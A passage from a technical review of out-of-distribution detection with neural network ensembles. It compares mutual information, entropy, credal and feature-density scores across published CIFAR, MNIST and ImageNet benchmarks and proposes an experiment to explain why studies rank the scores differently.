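Suppose four networks give "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Their MI is 0.368. If they are split into two groups, each with one 0.9 network and one 0.1 network, both groups predict 0.5 and the MI between the groups is zero. All of the disagreement is now within the groups, so a detector that compares only the groups' predictions cannot measure it. Larger groups have the same effect without careful pairing, because their mean predictions approach the same average. In a regression example with four training points, Kirsch found that the uncertainty at inputs between those points shrank steadily as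 the groups grew from 1 to 64 networks.

To test whether a wide network contains hidden disagreement in the same way, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network trained on MNIST by searching for subsets of its weights that still classified digits well but differed from one another as much as possible. The MI of the extracted ensemble nearly matched that of ten separately trained wide networks, which suggests that the wide network contained varied parts. But recovering this disagreement did not by itself improve detection. When he used entropy to tell digits from clothes, the extracted ensemble did worse than the original single network.

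He also cites a theory of infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent, which he takes to mean that they reach the same function from any random start. He calls the theory's link to his explanation speculative. However, infinite width does not always remove disagreement, since the Gaussian processes of D'Angelo and Henning correspond to infinitely wide networks and remain uncertain away from the data.

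### Asking about the distribution directly

Giving the classifier an extra class for everything else works if the examples of that class resemble the unfamiliar images that will arrive, but usually nobody knows what those will be. With the extra class, the pigeon has a well-defined label, "neither", with probability 1. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly classified bottles and cans as "neither", but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

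Another remedy, outlier exposure, keeps the original classes and trains the network to give them all equal probability on a set of unrelated images. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, this improved detection of most sets of new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of the known classes that had been altered or came from a different source.

A third approach ignores labels and models how likely each image is under the training distribution, $p(x)$. Even a perfect model of $p(x)$ would not settle the question, because by Bayes' rule the odds that $x$ is unfamiliar are proportional to

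$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

and the numerator depends on where the unfamiliar inputs come from. Take a one-dimensional case from Li and colleagues, with familiar inputs normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with variance 1. An input of −3 is far rarer in the training data than an input of 1. But if the two kinds are equally common, the input at 1 is as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while the one at −3 is almost certainly familiar.

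Critics of label-based scores want detectors to determine whether an image is unfamiliar. That question has no single answer until someone specifies what unfamiliar images look like, so every practical detector has to rely on some substitute for it. This somewhat weakens the case against label-based scores.

### Replies

The simplest reply is that the scores work on common benchmarks. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) tested several credal scores with a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The credal wrapper, an entropy-range score that Wang and colleagues proposed for ensembles, had an AUROC of 91.8% against CIFAR-100 and 97.1% against SVHN. A score based on differences between ensemble members could not separate these datasets so well if the members usually agreed on inputs far from the training data.

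Li and colleagues accept that label-based scores sometimes give reasonable results. They object that good results on one kind of image don't guarantee good results on another, and that an average over a test set can hide a total failure on part of it, as with the striped textures.

Another reply is that many applications only require knowing whether to trust the label, not where the image came from. An ambiguous familiar photograph should then be flagged, and a blurred dog that the classifier still recognises should not. This answers the objection about familiar images with several valid labels, but label uncertainty would still miss the dogs that LeNet-5 classified as trucks, because those wrong labels had high confidence.

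Label uncertainty is not guaranteed to work for unknown classes under this narrower aim either. Hofman and colleagues' proof that total risk suits selective prediction assumes that the correct label is one of the known classes. If a classifier with only the classes "cat" and "dog" is given a pigeon, both labels are wrong, so the true probability of error is 100%. The estimated probability of error is one minus the largest probability in the mean prediction, which cannot exceed 50% with two classes.

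Löhr and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that proof, address this objection in a caveat after their OOD results, citing Li and colleagues. They say that they do not resolve the problem, but claim that their own score is less vulnerable to it because it compares each new image with the training data instead of comparing several models' labels.

Their method adds up the training images whose internal features resemble those of the new image, giving closer ones more weight. The total is the evidence $e(x)$. The weighted labels of these training images give a local estimate $\hat p$ of the class probabilities, and the method treats as plausible every prediction $p$ for which

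$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e(x)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, evidence of 100 allows a divergence of only 0.0005, so all plausible predictions are nearly the same. Evidence of 0.1 allows 0.51, which is enough for the plausible predictions to include an even split between two classes when the local estimate is (0.9, 0.1). An image with few similar training images therefore gets high epistemic uncertainty, even if all members of an ensemble would agree on its label.

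| Score, CIFAR-10 as familiar data | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper (ensemble) | 91.8% | 91.2% | 97.1% | 92.0% |
| Local evidence (one network) | 93.1% | 92.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

The method based on local evidence had the best AUROC on all four sets, 0.9 to 2.1 points above the credal wrapper, with little variation over three runs. But it still depends on a classifier's features. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, and found that the features of unfamiliar dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. A standard feature-distance score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Here, the cats in the training set would count as evidence for the dog, so the local method would probably be confident too.

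## Why the studies rank the scores differently

Some studies find that mutual information (MI) is the best score for OOD detection, while others find it worse than the entropy of a single network. Part of this conflict arises because the studies compared different things. The table below covers the main studies but leaves out ImageNet-O because of how its makers selected the images. The last row is from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, in which Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues tested ensembles of five different architectures.

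| Study | Scores | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ensemble | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier | MI, Brier and zero-one Bregman information | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Places365, SVHN | 5 ResNet18s | MI best |
| Turkoglu and colleagues | MI, ensemble entropy | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 4 vision transformers | MI ahead by 0.6 points |
| Xia and Bouganis | MI, ensemble and average entropy, energy | 200 ImageNet classes | Eight sets | 5 ResNet-50s | Energy best, MI poor |
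| Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues | MI, ensemble entropy, credal entropies | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | SVHN, Tiny ImageNet | 5 ResNet-50s | Highest credal entropy best, MI worst |
| Kotelevskii and Panov | Bayes, excess and total risk | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | SVHN, the other CIFAR set, blurred photographs | 20 ResNet18s or VGG19s | Total risk best on average |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | MI, ensemble entropy | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | SVHN, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 5 networks of one architecture | Entropy ahead of MI in 15 of 25 comparisons |

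Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier compared MI only with other measures of disagreement. Suppose entropy has an AUROC of 90% on some test, MI 86% and the Brier version 85%. They would correctly report MI as the best of the scores they compared, while Xia and Bouganis would correctly report it as a poor score because entropy does better.

The studies still disagree about how much MI and entropy differ in performance, and sometimes about which is better. They also differ in how ambiguous the familiar images are, how the unfamiliar images differ from them, and which ensembles they use.

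### Ambiguous familiar images

A detector that scores images by entropy can mistake an ambiguous familiar image for an unfamiliar one, and MI is supposed to avoid this. Mukhoti and colleagues used the same argument to explain why entropy often performs better than MI. If nearly all the familiar images are clear, high ensemble entropy is a sign of an unfamiliar image, whether it comes from average entropy or from MI. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are curated datasets with few ambiguous images, so tests on them rarely reveal this mistake. In a sample of ten papers on OOD detection, Mukhoti and colleagues found only two that had tried MI, and none that examined this mistake.

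How much ambiguity it takes to change the ranking follows from the definition of AUROC, which compares a random unfamiliar image with a random familiar one. If a share $a$ of the familiar images is ambiguous, then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{clear}} + a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

Suppose entropy has an AUROC of 95% against clear familiar images and 50% against ambiguous ones, while MI has 90% against both. Entropy is the better score when fewer than about 11% of the familiar images are ambiguous, and MI is better when more are. Two studies with different shares of ambiguous images can therefore rank the scores differently, even if these AUROCs are the same in both.

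To expose the problem, Mukhoti and colleagues created a dataset called Dirty-MNIST. They used a generative model to blend pairs of digits into 60,000 ambiguous training images, and drew the labels for each image from the class probabilities of an ensemble. They then added the same number of ordinary MNIST digits. After training single networks on this mixture, they tested how well two scores separated its digits from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes:

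| Network | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Entropy's overall AUROC of 84% is fairly low for such an easy distinction, but entropy still partly separated the ambiguous digits from the clothes. Ambiguous digits make up half of the test digits, so even if entropy separated the clear digits from the clothes perfectly, its AUROC on the ambiguous ones was at least 68%.

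The feature-density score doesn't use the predicted labels. Mukhoti and colleagues took the features $z$ that the last convolutional layer computes for each training image, and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class. The density for a new image is

$$q(z) = \sum_y q(y)\, q(z \mid y)$$

where $q(y)$ is the share of training images in class $y$. A low density marks the image as unfamiliar. An ambiguous digit can still have a high density, because the network trained on many similar ones. If the density is high, the entropy of the prediction then indicates whether the image is ambiguous.

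This works only if the network gives familiar and unfamiliar images different features. A classifier can map both to the same features, a problem known as feature collapse. To prevent it, Mukhoti and colleagues wanted distances between features to stay roughly in line with distances between images:

$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \le d\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \le K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

The lower bound keeps the features of different images apart, and the upper bound stops a small change in an image from causing a huge change in its features. The lower bound relies on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and the upper bound relies on spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch distances. Only the ResNet-18 in the table has both residual connections and spectral normalisation.

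The Dirty-MNIST detection test used no ensembles, so it shows a weakness of entropy but doesn't show that MI avoids it. The closest evidence for MI comes from active learning. Mukhoti and colleagues used an ensemble of three ResNet-18s to select images to label from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous digits. Selecting by MI gave much better accuracy than selecting by ensemble entropy, which is the expected result if MI is low on ambiguous digits.

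However, the ambiguous digits may have favoured MI. To remove meaningless blends, Mukhoti and colleagues filtered the generated images by the MI of an earlier ensemble. They trained new networks for the experiments, but if the members of one ensemble agree on a digit, the members of the next probably will too. The test therefore contained few of the ambiguous images on which MI would have done badly.

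In the active learning experiments in *probly*, by contrast, Hofman and colleagues found that total uncertainty consistently selected more useful examples than epistemic uncertainty on two tabular datasets, and did at least as well on CIFAR-10. They suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels help. A pool with sixty ambiguous digits for every clear one is too extreme to be a good guide to how much ambiguity matters in ordinary data.

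### Near and far images at larger scale

The same paper includes a test on ImageNet with ResNet50 networks. For near-OOD images, Hofman and colleagues used SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from the classes most easily confused with the training classes, and NINCO, whose makers inspected all 5,879 photographs to make sure they showed no training class. For far-OOD images they used iNaturalist and Textures. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over three runs:

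| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Feature density | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| Laplace approximation | 78.5% | 82.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| Credal wrapper | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| Credal relative likelihood | 80.6% | 82.7% |

The deep ensemble was 4.1 points better than a single network on far-OOD images but only 0.6 points better on near-OOD images. An average over both kinds would hide most of this difference. Feature density separated digits from clothes almost perfectly, but it was nearly 10 points worse than a single network on near-OOD images. This result fits poorly with the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, which puts single-network methods of this kind in the top tier for OOD detection.

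The benchmark doesn't show whether MI or entropy is better for near-OOD images, because it reports only one AUROC per method. Each AUROC uses the measure of epistemic uncertainty from the paper that introduced the method. For the credal wrapper, that measure is the entropy range, the highest entropy in the credal set minus the lowest. Two methods can therefore differ in how the networks were trained, how their predictions are represented and which score is used.

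Gillis and Trappenberg recommend treating the method that produces the predictions separately from the measure that summarises them, since most combinations of the two are possible. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by computing six epistemic scores from the same collection of predictions for each model. Three of the scores treat the predictions as a sample, and the other three convert them into a credal set, as the credal wrapper does.

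MI and the entropy range are two of the six. With two classes, three of the others are easy to describe:

- Label-wise variance is the Brier version of Bregman information.
- The Wasserstein score adds up the distances between the members' predictions and their median.
- The generalised Hartley measure is the width of the range of probabilities that the members give to one class.

Epistemic scores can disagree about the same predictions. If two ensemble members assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95 to the first of two classes, MI is 0.142 and the entropy range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy over all probabilities from 0.5 to 0.95, is 0.495. If the members instead assign 0.05 and 0.95, they predict different classes and MI rises to 0.495, but the entropy range stays the same. The highest entropy is still at 0.5, and the lowest is unchanged because 0.05 and 0.95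 have the same entropy.

The following AUROCs are for deep ensembles of five networks, averaged over ten runs. SeaShip contains photographs of six kinds of ship, and its corrupted version adds effects such as noise, frost and fog.

| Familiar, unfamiliar | MI | Label-wise variance | Wasserstein | Entropy range | Generalised Hartley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaShip, ships from other datasets | 91.53% | 90.85% | 92.35% | 90.23% | 92.40% |
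| SeaShip, corrupted SeaShip | 88.15% | 87.82% | 89.90% | 84.96% | 90.28% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 78.18% | 78.06% | 83.26% | 79.50% | 84.45% |
| CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST | 88.52% | 86.53% | 89.07% | 89.12% | 89.68% |

The sixth score, maximum mean imprecision, did worse than the Hartley measure in every row.

The Wasserstein score did better than MI in all four rows, by up to 5.1 points, though both were computed from the same predictions. So a poor result for MI doesn't always mean that disagreement is a poor score. But Wang and colleagues didn't test entropy or any other measure of total uncertainty, so their results don't show whether a better measure of disagreement would beat total uncertainty.

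The table also makes it harder to interpret the credal wrapper's lead over the deep ensemble on ImageNet. The wrapper's score, the entropy range, was better than MI when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and worse when SeaShip was. The Hartley measure, which uses the same credal sets, was better than MI in every row. A credal method's ranking can therefore depend on the score used with it. The Hartley measure isn't practical on ImageNet because it has to be calculated over every subset of the classes. CIFAR-10's ten classes have 1,024 subsets, while ImageNet's thousand classes have about $10^{301}$.

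MI does not always beat label-wise variance either, although it did in the experiments by Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier. In other experiments, MI scored higher in all four comparisons with the deep ensemble, but lower in three of four with Monte Carlo dropout. On corrupted ships with dropout, for example, MI scored 76.3% and label-wise variance 78.9%.

The choice of which dataset is in-distribution can change the results. Averaged over the six kinds of model that Wang and colleagues tested, MI had an AUROC of 76.6% when CIFAR-10 was in-distribution and SVHN was out-of-distribution, and 97.7% when the two were swapped. The entropy range had a higher AUROC than MI in the first case and a lower one in the second.

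### The ensemble itself

Results for the same score and the same datasets also differ widely between studies. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC of MI for a five-member deep ensemble was 78.2% in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, 87.2% in that by Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 89.6% in that by Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, and 97.2% for the best architecture that Mukhoti and colleagues tried. These values span 19 points, whereas MI and entropy differed by at most about 5 points on this pair of datasets in the studies that measured both, so comparing MI from one paper with entropy from another is of little use.

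The clearest evidence on the effect of the ensemble comes from the five architectures that Mukhoti and colleagues tested. They trained all of them in the same way, with five members per ensemble, and averaged the results over 25 runs. This table gives the AUROC of MI minus that of ensemble entropy, in percentage points:

| Architecture | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
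|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | −0.55 | −0.80 | +0.84 | −2.54 | −0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.66 | −0.11 | +0.35 | +0.82 | +3.90 |
| ResNet-110 | −0.35 | −0.54 | −0.65 | +1.43 | +0.82 |
| DenseNet-121 | −0.03 | +0.06 | −0.28 | +0.04 | +0.28 |
| VGG-16 | −1.80 | −0.58 | +1.08 | −7.55 | −2.39 |

For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, changing only the architecture moved MI from 7.6 points behind entropy to 1.4 points ahead. VGG-16 is the only one of the five architectures without skip connections. Kotelevskii and Panov used a deeper version of it, VGG19, in some of their ensembles, which may help explain why they found MI and the other estimates of excess risk especially weak when CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset. MI did not show this weakness on CIFAR-100 with the two ResNets and the DenseNet in the table above.

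Accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences in ranking. On CIFAR-100, MI did worse than entropy on both out-of-distribution datasets for only two architectures, the most accurate (Wide-ResNet, 82.8%) and the least accurate (VGG-16, 77.8%).

#### The number of members

Small ensembles should hurt MI more than entropy, because MI depends on how far the members' predictions spread, and it takes more members to estimate a spread well than to estimate an average. If the predictions are roughly normally distributed, an estimate of their variance has a standard deviation of 71% of the true variance with five members, and 32% with twenty. This random error makes images harder to rank by MI.

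The available experiments don't isolate the effect of ensemble size. On ImageNet-O, Mukhoti and colleagues found MI 4.3 points ahead of entropy with three ResNet-50s, and Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues found it 15.5 points ahead with five. A larger lead with more networks is expected, but the two teams trained their networks separately, so the difference could come from the training.

More predictions don't help much if they come from similar networks. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout used ten predictions per image and the deep ensemble only five, yet mutual information did better with the deep ensemble on all four pairs of datasets. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the strongest uncertainty estimates come from complete networks that reached different solutions in training. The ImageNet networks in *probly* started from weights already trained on ImageNet.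 If the ensemble members all started from the same weights, they had less opportunity to reach different solutions than networks with separate random starts.

#### Overconfidence

Overconfidence also changes how MI and entropy rank images. In the earlier example where MI reversed the ranking, two members predicted (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) for a familiar image, and (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) for an unfamiliar one. Multiplying all the logits by five makes the networks more confident without changing which class has the highest probability:

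| Image | Logits | Average entropy | MI | Ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Original | 0.509 | 0.102 | 0.611 |
| Unfamiliar | Original | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.693 |
| Familiar | Times five | 0.347 | 0.216 | 0.562 |
| Unfamiliar | Times five | 0.360 | 0.334 | 0.693 |

With the larger logits, MI no longer ranks the familiar image as more suspicious, which matches the ranking by entropy. If every member gave all its probability to one class, the members' average entropy would be zero and MI would equal ensemble entropy on every image. The two scores should therefore be closer when the members are very confident.

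Temperature scaling, a common correction, could affect the comparison. It divides all the logits by a constant, chosen to make the probabilities on familiar images more accurate. For overconfident networks the constant is above 1, so average entropy rises, and MI and ensemble entropy can differ more. A study that applies the correction before computing the scores may find a larger gap between them than one that doesn't, even with the same networks.

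The published results are not enough to test this. On CIFAR-100, the VGG-16 ensemble had the largest calibration error of the five architectures (5.3%) and also the largest gap between MI and entropy. But Mukhoti and colleagues measured calibration after temperature scaling and only on familiar images, and the networks' confidence on house numbers could be quite different. Calibration error is also the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident.

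### An experiment to separate the causes

A test could separate these explanations by computing every score from the same predictions and changing one condition at a time. It would include ensemble entropy, average entropy, the members' total risk, MI and the Wasserstein score. Feature density and energy, which are not computed from the label probabilities, would be useful comparisons.

To vary ambiguity, the experimenters could use CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In *probly*, Hofman and colleagues used these labels to check whether credal sets contained the human label distribution, but not for OOD detection. The experimenters could treat images on which people disagreed as ambiguous, which would avoid the bias of choosing them by an ensemble's MI. They could then measure each score's AUROC separately against clear and ambiguous images,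 and use the formula above to calculate it for any mixture of the two.

CIFAR-10 probably has too few ambiguous photographs to teach a network much about ambiguity. A second version of the experiment could therefore add blended images to the training set, with labels drawn in known proportions, as in Dirty-MNIST but without the MI filter.

To vary the kind of shift, the test set should include sharp, blurred and recoloured images of both known and new classes. The experimenters could then measure the effect of new classes separately from the effect of blur, which Kotelevskii and Panov's test sets did not allow.

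A study could train twenty networks of each of two architectures, one with skip connections and one without. Testing random subsets of three, five and ten networks would show the effect of ensemble size without further training, and rescaling the logits would show the effect of confidence. Repeating all of this with newly trained networks would show which gaps between scores are larger than the variation between ensembles.

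Each explanation predicts a different result. If ambiguity is the main cause, MI should improve relative to entropy as the share of ambiguous familiar images rises, regardless of the unfamiliar images. If the kind of shift matters most, the gap between the two scores should change between blurred and sharp images or between known and new classes, even when all the familiar images are clear. If the ensemble matters most, the gap should change with the architecture, the number of members or the scale of the logits, even with the same images.

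Some of the missing results need no new training. Any team that computed mutual information by subtracting average entropy from ensemble entropy already had both entropies for every image. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier could add the missing entropy columns to their tables from their saved predictions, as could Wang and colleagues.
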